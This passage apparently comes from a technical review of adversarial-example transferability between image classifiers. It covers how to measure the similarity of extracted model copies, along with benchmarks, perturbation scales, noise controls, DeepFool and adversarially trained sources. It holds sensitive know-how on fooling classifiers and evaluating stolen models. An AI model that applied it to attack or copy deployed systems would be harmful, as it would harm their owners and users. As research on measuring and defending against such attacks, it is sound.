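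Two of the experiments above used similar settings but produced different transfer rates. Jiang and Chen crafted momentum examples on ResNet-50 with ten steps and ε = 16/255, as did Wang, Ge and colleagues. Both teams included all 1,000 of their images when calculating the transfer rate. The examples fooled Inception-v3 51.9% of the time in the first experiment and 37.4% in the second. The teams used different images and slightly different step sizes, and they may have used different weights. Inception-v3 may also have mislabelled more of Jiang and Chen's clean images.

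Li and colleagues found that preprocessing by the target had a smaller effect. Deployed classifiers often resize and crop an image before labelling it, which can disturb the perturbation. For iterative FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50, the targets' average error rate was 13.8% without these operations and 12.2% with them.

### Comparing thirty methods on equal terms

By 2023, researchers had proposed dozens of techniques and usually compared each new one with a few weak predecessors. Li and colleagues built TA-Bench to compare more than 30 of them under the same conditions. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly, ten source models, ε = 8/255, and 100 steps for the iterative methods. They report the targets' accuracy, which is converted to error rates here.

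IR, VT (the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM) and TAIG were proposed with different explanations of why they transfer well, but all three average gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image at each step. Li and colleagues built simple baselines that used the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradient computations, without the methods' other ideas, and these baselines did slightly better. Averaging therefore seems to have been the main cause of the improvement. The original comparisons were uneven despite using the same number of steps, because the three methods used more gradient computations per step.

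Combining simple techniques had a far larger effect than most new techniques. Iterative FGSM caused an average error rate of 8.4%. Adding random noise, random resizing, random shifts, a form of momentum and the random removal of patches from the perturbation raised this to 57.6%, but two further transformations lowered the rate by one to two points.

This stronger combination also changed which methods looked useful. The feature-based method NAA raised the average error rate of iterative FGSM from 8.4% to 27.4%, the best result among methods that change the loss or gradient calculation. But adding NAA to the combination gave an error rate of 57.4%, slightly lower than the combination alone.

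Changing the technique also changed the ranking of source models, which matters more for extraction. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four modified versions. RFA uses adversarial training, and DRA fine-tunes the model so that its gradients push images away from the normal data. LGV and MoreBayesian both fine-tune the model into a set of slightly different versions for the attacker to use.

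| Source model | Error rate with iterative FGSM | Error rate with the combination |
|---|---|---|
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| LGV | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |

In TA-Bench, the two best source models under iterative FGSM are the two worst under the combination. Switching from FGSM to PGD, a smaller change, barely affected the ranking of four copies in Beetham and colleagues' extraction experiment. TA-Bench's modified models differ more drastically than four copies of one classifier probably would, so its result suggests that rankings of copies could also reverse but can't be used to estimate how often.

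Weak comparisons remained common after TA-Bench. In the 2026 benchmark, several newer gradient methods did worse than the older VMI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing new techniques with others of the same kind, since different kinds can be combined. They also recommend reporting how much computation each technique needs.

### Different programs for the same attack

Two researchers who both report using PGD may have run different calculations. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They kept each program's default settings almost everywhere and allowed at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations.

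They scored each program on how much it reduced a model's accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. Let $A_i$ be the area under the curve of accuracy against ε for program $i$, and $A^*$ the area for an ideal attack that takes the best result from any program on each image. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

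$$\text{optimality}_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

A program that matches the ideal attack scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%. A program's overall score is its average over several target models.

The largest differences involved APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. By default, ART used five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could explore smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, with the usual per-pixel limit, the AdvLib library's version scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. The two had different default loss functions, but Cinà and colleagues did not test whether that caused the whole gap.

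They also found that many programs return the image from the last step, even if an earlier one was better, and that some crash under certain conditions. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise researchers to check an attack's code before relying on it.

AttackBench measures attacks on the model whose gradients they use, so its scores do not predict transfer. An attack that fools the source model better may even transfer worse, as iterative FGSM does. But if a restart count or a default loss can change white-box results this much, "PGD at 8/255" does not fully describe how a researcher crafted the examples.

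### From independent models to extracted copies

The transfer benchmarks mostly use source models trained independently of the target. An extracted copy is trained on the target's outputs, which may reverse some of the results. Overfitting adversarial examples to the source hurts transfer only where the source's gradient differs from the target's. If the copy is exact, overfitting to it is the same as fitting the target, so the technique with the highest white-box success rate will also transfer best.

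Extraction experiments fit this account. In the 2026 benchmark, replacing FGSM with its iterative version lowered the rate on VGG-16 by 18 points. When Juuti and colleagues made the same change on a copy of a digit classifier, the rate more than doubled, and Beetham and colleagues' rates also rose when they replaced FGSM with PGD. The images and perturbation sizes also differed, so the closeness of the copies may not be the only reason for the difference. A researcher can't use a technique's effect in these benchmarks to correct a published extraction score, because even the direction of the correction could be wrong.

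The techniques that transfer best between independent models have another drawback as a test of copying. OPS examples crafted on ResNet-50 fooled each of the seven ordinary targets more than 90% of the time, although ResNet-50 was not a copy of any of them. A substitute could score just as well under OPS at that ε without having learned anything from its queries. Plain PGD is probably more informative for measuring similarity, because its examples overfit the source and should transfer well only if the target shares the source's peculiarities.

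## How perturbation size changes the transfer rate

Changing ε alone can change a transfer rate by more than fifty percentage points and alter which crafting technique performs best. At ε = 4/255, a pixel value can move by at most 4 levels out of 255 in either direction, which few people would notice. At ε = 0.25, it can move by almost 64 levels, a quarter of the way from black to white.

### Converting ε between scales

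Researchers can compare budgets only after converting them to one pixel scale. If pixel values run from $a$ to $b$ and the budget on that scale is $\varepsilon'$, the budget on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon'}{b-a}$$

If the program divides pixel values by their standard deviation σ, a budget of $\varepsilon'$ on the scaled values equals a budget of $\varepsilon = \sigma\varepsilon'$ on the original values. The table converts four common budgets, using the round value σ = 0.25 as an example.

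| Pixel scale | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | 63.75 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 63.75 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Divided by σ = 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |

The number 0.063 appears in three rows, where it stands for 16, 8 and 4 levels, so ε = 0.063 could be any of these if a paper doesn't give the scale. The scale can also differ between models in one experiment. In *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021), the inputs to Inception-v3 had a range of 2 and those to ResNet-50 and VGG-19 had a range of 255, so a change of 1 was half the full range for Inception-v3 and a single level for the other two.

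Published conversions also need checking. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, give 25, 45 and 67 levels as the approximate equivalents of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but multiplying by 255 gives 25.5, 51 and 76.5.

Converting between a per-pixel limit and a limit on Euclidean length also requires the image size. If all $n$ pixel values move by ε, the length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 therefore allows a length of up to 0.88 for an MNIST digit, 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 12.2 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over the large photograph moves each value by only a third of a level, and rounding to whole levels would erase that change. The root-mean-square change divides the length by $\sqrt{n}$, which removes this dependence on image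 size, and it never exceeds ε.

### Equal budgets, unequal difficulty

The same ε, measured on the same scale and in the same norm, may be large for one classifier and small for another. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated the smallest perturbation that fools each of several classifiers. The largest change to any pixel, as a fraction of the image's maximum pixel value, averaged 0.10 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits and 0.008 for a network called NIN on CIFAR-10 photographs. A budget of 0.03 is therefore less than a third of LeNet's average and almost four times NIN's. Relative to these averages, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 is a looser budget than the 0.25 that many papers use on MNIST, which is two and a half times LeNet's average. The dataset isn't the only cause of the difference, since the average for another digit classifier was just 0.04.

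Image size probably matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that small changes add up over more pixels in a larger image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the Euclidean length of the smallest alteration, relative to that of the image, was about 0.2 for LeNet on digits and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs, roughly a hundred times smaller.

These figures are for fooling a model with its own gradients, but the minimum useful ε for transfer also varies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) covers aerial and satellite images that record many wavelengths of light. At ε = 0.01, some adversarial examples transferred on two of its three datasets, but none did on the third, which consists of crops and soils. The paper suggests this is because the crop and soil classes look so alike that different networks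 rely on different small parts of the spectrum.

### The same techniques at 16/255 and 4/255

Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a perturbation size of ε = 16/255 as common practice in transfer benchmarks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of that choice by running their comparison of seven techniques on ResNet-50 at both 16/255 and 4/255. They used the same three targets and 500 clean-correct images both times, with ten steps of size ε/4.

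| Technique | Average transfer at 16/255 | Average transfer at 4/255 | White-box success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 99.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 100.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 94.2% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 100.0% |

The smaller alterations still fooled ResNet-50 at least 94% of the time, so failed crafting does not explain the drop in transfer rates. Most of these alterations crossed ResNet-50's decision boundary but not those of the other models.

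When the perturbation size fell from 16/255 to 4/255, PGD kept 45% of its transfer rate, OPS 20% and BFA 13%. Because these shares differ so much, no single factor can convert a published score at 16/255 into an estimate for 4/255.

BFA ranked above AWT, and AWT above MEF, at 16/255, but this order reversed at 4/255. The differences are small, and another set of images might change either result. Each average covers 1,500 attempts (500 images on three targets), in which BFA had 30 more successes than MEF at 16/255 and 25 fewer at 4/255. OPS led clearly at both sizes, but its lead over PGD shrank from 66 points at 16/255 to 11.5 at 4/255.

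An extracted copy's transfer rate would probably fall less at a small ε than the rates of these independently trained models did, because the copy's decision boundaries should lie closer to the target's.

### Targeted examples

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried to make the targets give one particular wrong label. At 16/255, OPS succeeded 11.7% of the time on average, MEF 1.6%, and every other technique less than 1%. At 4/255, OPS succeeded 0.3% of the time and the other six techniques never did.

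Some of these attacks failed on ResNet-50 itself, before transfer was tested. At 4/255, AWT never made ResNet-50 give the chosen label, so we can't infer anything about the targets from its transfer rate of zero. BFA succeeded on ResNet-50 only 23.4% of the time and MEF 27.2%. PGD's result is more informative, because its examples worked on ResNet-50 99.4% of the time but never transferred. Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't recommend targeted transfer at 4/255 as a main test, because it can't produce a useful ranking when almost everything scores zero.

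A larger perturbation does not always help a targeted attack transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) crafted targeted examples on each of five ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other four. The chosen label transferred 0% to 4% of the time with a root-mean-square perturbation of about 23 pixel levels, and 0% to 5% of the time with about 31.

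### Shared weaknesses or general damage

An altered image can fool a second model for two reasons. The alteration may follow a direction in which both models are vulnerable, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues call a shared adversarial direction. Or it may degrade the image so much that many models would mislabel it, even if they had nothing in common. Only the first is evidence that the two models are similar, but an ordinary transfer rate counts both.

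They recommend a budget of 4/255 for untargeted tests, because small perturbations do less general damage, and 16/255 for targeted tests, because a damaged image is unlikely to receive one chosen label out of a thousand. Liu and colleagues confirmed this last point with random noise, which never produced the chosen label on any of their five classifiers.

But a smaller ε doesn't separate the two causes, because it also limits how far an example can move along a shared direction. Some examples that exploit a real common weakness therefore won't reach the target's boundary. So the fall in OPS's rate from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't show that damage caused the 57.6-point difference.

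Random noise of equal size provides a more direct check. For each image $x$, the researcher makes a second version

$$x^{\text{noise}} = x + \varepsilon s$$

where each entry of $s$ is +1 or −1 at random, and returns any value that has left the permitted range to its limit. The target's error rate on these versions shows how much harm a change of that size does without any information from the source model. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of a shared direction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use random sign noise to study how some defences respond, but they do not report this control for their transfer rates.

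Liu and colleagues did report a similar one, adding Gaussian noise to 100 images that all five classifiers labelled correctly. They measured the size of the noise as the root-mean-square change, in levels. The untargeted examples from the other four models had perturbations of about 23 levels, and the last column gives the lowest error rate that any of the four models' examples produced.

| Target | Errors, noise of 5 levels | Errors, noise of 14 levels | Errors, noise of 24 levels | Errors, transferred examples (lowest) |
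|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.6% | 8.8% | 16.9% | 61% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 14.5% | 62% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 66% |
| VGG-16 | 2.5% | 12.1% | 26.4% | 79% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.7% | 11.5% | 33.2% | 82% |

For every pair of models, the error rate was at least 44 percentage points higher on the transferred examples than on images with noise of about the same size. Noise-like damage therefore doesn't explain most of the transfer. But GoogLeNet still misclassified a third of the images with noise alone, so leaving out the noise control would have exaggerated the models' similarity.

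In the July 2026 experiment, PGD's transfer rates were 2.8% at 4/255 and 6.2% at 16/255, close to the effect of noise of roughly the same sizes on the 2016 classifiers. PGD may have transferred no better than noise. But the three newer targets may tolerate noise better than the older ones did, and only a noise test on those targets would show whether PGD outperformed it.

The effect of noise also depends on the images. Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly and applied random noise or a change of contrast, changing no pixel by more than 38 levels. For 9,615 of them, about half, at least one classifier's prediction changed. Adversarial examples made from these images transferred far more often than those made from the rest. When the team repeatedly drew 1,000 images at random from the full set, the transfer rate for the same pair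 of models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws.

Equal-size noise probably underestimates general damage. Its effects on neighbouring pixels tend to cancel out, whereas an adversarial alteration often has a visible texture that could confuse unrelated models. A researcher could keep the texture by adding each alteration to a different image from the one it was made for. This control would tend to overestimate general damage, because some alterations fool a model on many images and would be counted as damage.

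### DeepFool and the smallest sufficient change

Oliynyk and colleagues got transfer rates of 0% to 16% with DeepFool, perhaps because its perturbations were too small to carry over from the copies to the target.

DeepFool has no ε to set. For a linear classifier with two classes, which chooses a label by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the shortest route to the boundary is a straight line at right angles to it:

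$$r = -\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image. Let $z_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$ and $c$ the label it first gave. For every other class, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary as

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k(x)-z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)-\nabla z_c(x)\|_2}$$

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated decision boundary, computes new gradients there and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually takes fewer than three rounds. They then multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just across the boundary. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but on their classifiers it found much smaller ones than FGSM did.

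An image made this way with DeepFool is only 2% further from the original image than the copy's boundary is. Suppose that, along the same line, the copy's boundary lies at distance $a$ from the original and the target's at distance $b$. If the line crosses each boundary once, the image fools the target only if $b$ is at most $1.02a$. DeepFool picks a direction in which the copy's boundary is unusually close, so the target's boundary in that direction will usually be further away, unless the two models are almost identical.

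The copies were often good by other measures. A ResNet-34 trained on 45,000 of the target's original images had a fidelity of 96.84%. The ResNet-18 copies whose queries included DeepFool examples had fidelities from 63% to 79%, although they learned only from artificial images. Oliynyk and colleagues do not match the transfer rates to individual copies, so we can't tell whether the more faithful copies transferred better. They also don't specify which examples they counted.

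The explanation based on perturbation size is speculative, as Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge, but an experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it more plausible. They crafted untargeted examples with one optimisation method at two step sizes. Between 0% and 16% of the examples transferred when the alterations averaged 1.2 to 1.6 levels, compared with 61% to 95% when they averaged about 23 levels. Liu and colleagues tested independent models and did not use DeepFool, so their result does not prove that perturbation size is also the cause for the extracted copies.

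A direct test would keep DeepFool's direction and multiply the alteration by larger and larger factors. If size is the problem, the transfer rate on good copies should rise well before random noise of the same size does much harm. The factor has to be limited, because a target that answers 7 has not been fooled if the altered 1 also looks like a 7 to a person. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged DeepFool alterations up to threefold for another experiment, and warn that such changes can turn one MNIST digit into another.

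### Curves instead of single points

Plotting transfer rate against perturbation size, ε, shows which sizes can be used to tell models apart. The table compares two sets of targets. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* also varied ε in its attacks on three commercial models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier labels it. They crafted adversarial examples on one purifier and tested them on eight others and on the classifier without a purifier.

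| Targets | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models, average | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Classifier with or without purifiers, average | 80.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% | not tested |
| Hardest purifier to fool | 58.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | not tested |
| Easiest purifier to fool | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | not tested |

The purifiers' transfer rates are 38 points apart at a perturbation size of 4/255 but all look the same at 16/255. Against the commercial models, the attack rarely works at 4/255 because the perturbation is too small. Using 4/255 for every target would therefore suit some but leave too little transfer to measure on others.

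Sometimes the transfer rate barely changes with perturbation size. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical image classifiers with perturbations from 2/255 to 32/255. Average transfer stayed at 75.5–79.0% between convolutional networks and 91.4–92.8% between vision transformers. The paper concludes that success is largely independent of perturbation size. But a perturbation of size zero cannot cause new errors, so either almost all of the rise occurred below 2/255, or many of the counted errors had another cause, such as images that the target already misclassified. Testing smaller perturbations and unperturbed images would distinguish these explanations.

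Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, build the curve from individual images. They take the direction of an alteration crafted on the source model and find the smallest distance along it that fools the target. Their curve gives the share of images for which that distance is less than $D$:

$$P(D) = \Pr(\text{smallest sufficient distance} < D)$$

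This method keeps only the perturbation's direction, so the ε used to craft it had a negligible effect on the results. The method differs slightly from counting errors at one fixed perturbation size, because a larger perturbation in the same direction can make the target model correct again. Liu and colleagues moved one image along a gradient from VGG-16 and found four separate stretches where ResNet-152 misclassified it, with correct answers in between.

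Maho and colleagues compare the transfer curve with two others for the same target. One comes from white-box attacks on the target itself, and the other from attacks that use only the target's answers to queries. If $\bar d_{\text{transfer}}$, $\bar d_{\text{white}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{query}}$ are the average smallest distances for the three, their score is

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{white}}}$$

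A score of 1 means the source model's directions are as good as the target's own gradients. A score of 0 means they are no better than the query attack, and a negative score means they are worse. For example, if the averages are 10 levels for the query attack, 2 for the white-box attack and 4 for the transfer attack, the score is 0.75.

The curves also show at which perturbation sizes a technique does better. DIM, which randomly resizes the image during crafting, reached a best score of 0.52, while the best ordinary white-box attack used as a source of directions reached 0.27. Yet Maho and colleagues found that DeepFool and another white-box attack beat DIM on images that needed only a small alteration, while DIM did much better on the rest. A test at a single small ε could therefore favour DeepFool's directions even if DIM's would do better at a larger ε.

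The query and white-box averages are the same for all copies of one target, so the average transfer distance is enough to rank the copies. Measuring it takes a few queries per image to search along each direction, which adds little expense on a researcher's own target but increases the fees on a hosted one.

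## How properties of the two models change the transfer rate

Two pairs of models can have very different transfer rates even when the images, crafting technique, ε and counting rule are the same. Part of the difference comes from how similar the models in each pair are. The rest comes from properties of each model alone, such as how easily the target's prediction changes and how smoothly the source's loss varies between neighbouring images.

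### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separate some of these influences with a short calculation. They measure how well an example transfers by the target's loss on it. Let $g_t$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the target's and source's losses at the unaltered image $x$. For a small alteration δ, the target's loss $\ell_t$ is roughly linear:

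$$\ell_t(x+\delta)\approx \ell_t(x)+\delta\cdot g_t$$

The attacker can't compute $g_t$, so chooses δ to increase the source's loss instead. If ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best choice is a step of length ε along the source's gradient, $\delta=\varepsilon g_s/\|g_s\|_2$. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta\ell_t\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta$$

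where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are identical, so cos θ is 1 and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$, the most that this approximation allows. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The size of the source's gradient cancels out, and only its direction matters.

With the usual per-pixel limit, the alteration is $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_s)$. Let $p$ be the share of the target's gradient, by absolute size, that lies at pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. The agreeing part raises the loss and the rest lowers it, so

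$$\Delta\ell_t\approx\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1\,(2p-1)$$

If the signs agree on 60% of the gradient, the alteration has a fifth of its white-box effect.

A transfer rate counts changed labels, which brings in another property of the target. Suppose the target's loss on an image has to rise by $m$ before its label changes. Under the Euclidean limit, the example succeeds if

$$\cos\theta>\frac{m}{\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2}$$

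With $m=1$ and ε = 0.2, the cosine must exceed 0.25 if the target's gradient has length 20, and 0.5 if it has length 10. A source with a cosine of 0.4 on every image would therefore have a transfer rate of 100% against the first target and 0% against the second, although it is equally well aligned with both. If the length were 4, even a white-box attack would fail.

When several copies of one target are compared on the same test images, $m$ and $g_t$ are the same for every copy, so in this approximation only alignment makes their transfer rates differ. Across different targets, the rate also depends on how fragile each target is, which is why we divide it by the white-box rate to get a normalised rate.

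Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images, then trained the sources on 5,900 others without querying the targets. The models included support vector machines, logistic regressions and small neural networks, each trained with light and with heavy regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. As the formula predicts, sources whose gradients aligned better with the target's came closer to the white-box error rate. Within each type of model, the heavily regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool.

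However, gradient size was a poor guide to how easily models of different types could be fooled. One logistic regression had the largest gradients of any model but was not the easiest to fool. This may be because $m$ in the inequality can also differ between models.

### Smoothness of the source

The calculation assumes that each gradient stays constant within a distance ε of the image. A neural network's gradient usually changes within that distance, which is why iterative attacks can overfit the source.

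Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure a model's smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A smooth model has a small σ. Over a distance ε, curvature can raise the loss by up to about $\sigma\varepsilon^2/2$, so doubling ε quadruples the effect of curvature but only doubles the linear effect. They also adapt an earlier lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with gradient similarity and with the source's smoothness, and falls as either model makes more errors on ordinary images. Because a lower bound doesn't predict the actual rate, they tested the effects of gradient similarity and smoothness by experiment.

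They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in different ways and crafted PGD examples on each version. The table gives the average untargeted transfer rate to four independently trained classifiers.

| How the source was trained | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix, strong setting | 13.1% | 19.1% |
| CutMix, mild setting | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial training | 57.0% | 86.9% |
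| SAM | 75.9% | 97.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 81.0% | 98.4% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) looks for weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. Jacobian regularisation penalises outputs that change quickly as the pixels change. Adversarial training alters the training images to fool the model and teaches it to label them correctly.

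With a perturbation budget of 4/255, changing the training method alone changed the transfer rate by 68 percentage points. The data augmentations that produced the most accurate source models also gave the lowest transfer rates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that augmentation changes the data the source learns from, which makes its gradients less aligned with the targets' gradients.

They offer a similar explanation for why adversarial training against very small alterations makes a model a better source, while training against larger ones makes it a worse source. In their measurements, training against small alterations made the model much smoother and reduced gradient similarity only slightly. With larger alterations, smoothness hardly improved further while similarity kept falling. This qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues, who found that heavily regularised sources transfer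 better on average and recommended using them, because a smoother source helps only if its gradient stays similar to the target's.

### Adversarially trained sources

Changing the source model can affect the transfer rate more than changing the crafting technique. In their July 2026 paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues crafted PGD examples at 16/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer. Against ordinary classifiers, the average transfer rate was 6.2% for the ResNet-50 examples and 78.5% for the Swin-B examples. The ResNet-50 average covers three targets, while the Swin-B average covers four, including an ordinary Swin-B with the same architecture as the source. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B together, which are in both averages and match neither source, the rates were 5.9% for the ResNet-50 examples and 69.7% for the Swin-B examples.

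This comparison varied both the architecture and the training, so it can't show how much each contributed. The architecture of an ordinary source model can matter a lot. Adversarial examples made with the OPS technique on ConvNeXt-B fooled ViT-B and Swin-B 94.7% of the time on average, compared with 66.1% for those made on ResNet-50.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared adversarially trained and ordinary versions of the same architectures. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures with a training budget of 2/255 and took the ordinary versions from a public library. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight larger ones as targets. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16/255, using MIG, a momentum technique that averages the source's gradients over progressively brighter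 versions of the image. The table converts the targets' accuracy to error rates.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 86.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 51.9% | 67.1% |

Adversarially trained sources did better against both kinds of target, by 35 and 6 points. Comparisons across a row are less reliable because the rates include errors the targets make even on unaltered photographs. The 36 adversarially trained models mislabelled between 28% and 50% of those photographs, which may explain much of the difference between 86.8% and 73.4%. Awad and colleagues interpret that difference as a weakness that adversarially trained models share.

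Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found the opposite for ordinary targets in a larger study, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which ran nine attacks on 181 models. Most of their "defended" models came from published work on adversarial training and similar methods. They subtracted each group's error rate on unaltered images, so the table shows only the errors that the attacks added, in percentage points. The defended source is the one with median robustness.

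| Dataset and ε | Target | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Transfer attacks work best when the source and target models are both defended or both undefended. Benchmarks usually craft adversarial examples only on undefended models, which can make defended targets look safer than they are.

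Fenaux and colleagues estimated the size of this error by treating attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of source. The researchers compared the attacker's expected success in this game with its expected success when only undefended sources are allowed. On CIFAR-10, allowing defended sources increased the added errors from 4.6 to 17.2 points, a factor of 3.73. On ImageNet, it increased them from 3.7 to 7.9 points, a factor of 2.15. The total error rate on CIFAR-10 rose by a smaller factor of about 1.7, from 16.9% to 29.5%.

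The two studies may disagree about ordinary targets because they used different perturbation sizes. Only fairly large perturbations fool a robust source, so examples made on it may not work well when ε is small. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found support for this on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where adversarial training of the source raised average transfer from 11% to 17% at 4/255, but from 59% to 97% at 16/255. Awad and colleagues also trained against very small perturbations, which tends to produce good sources. The defended models in the larger study were probably trained against larger perturbations, since many came from a leaderboard that tests models at 4/255 or 8/255.

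Fenaux and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples from more robust sources transfer better to defended targets. They used ten defended CIFAR-10 models from across the range of robustness and found correlations between source robustness and transfer rate of −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor. But ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a relationship that rises and then falls could produce a correlation near zero.

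The source's training also changes which crafting technique works best. Among ordinary classifiers at 4/255, OPS had about five times PGD's transfer rate. Among four adversarially trained ones, Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured rates of 5.9% for OPS and 5.8% for PGD. In Jiang and Chen's ImageNet experiments, random resizing reduced transfer from adversarially trained sources by an average of 10.3 points. A researcher who uses OPS or random resizing on every substitute may therefore favour the substitutes with ordinary training.

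### Matching architectures

Researchers often attribute high transfer rates to similar architectures, and experiments on extracted copies, such as those in *PRADA*, partly support this. Adversarial examples can also transfer well between models from the same family when neither was extracted from the other. Awad and colleagues report strong transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and from a tiny vision transformer to a larger one.

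Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between models that share an architecture but were trained differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 against an adversarially trained one at 4/255. PGD examples from the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and examples from the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. None of the seven techniques they tried exceeded 2.2% in the first direction or 6.4% in the second. Examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred slightly better to an adversarially trained vision transformer, ViT-B, fooling it 8.4% of the time.

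The target's resistance partly explains the low rate in the first direction, since a white-box attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded only 32.2% of the time. But the normalised rate is still only about 1%, compared with 5.6% in the other direction. Smoothness might explain this difference, because the attacks follow each source's gradient beyond the original image. Gradient alignment on the original images can't explain it, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the source.

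Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared maps of the pixels each model responds to, with every pixel value marked as positive, negative or insensitive according to the gradient. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers resembled one another even across architectures. For two ordinary classifiers, or one of each kind, the similarity was close to zero. Awad and colleagues saw something similar when they mapped which parts of an image influenced DenseNet-121. The adversarially trained version relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few maps can't establish why examples transfer, but both studies suggest that training can make different architectures rely on the same parts of an image.

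Architecture probably looks so important in extraction experiments because it is one of the few differences between the substitutes, which are usually trained in similar ways on the same target's outputs. It may matter less in comparisons between papers, where the training differs too.

### Extracting an adversarially trained target

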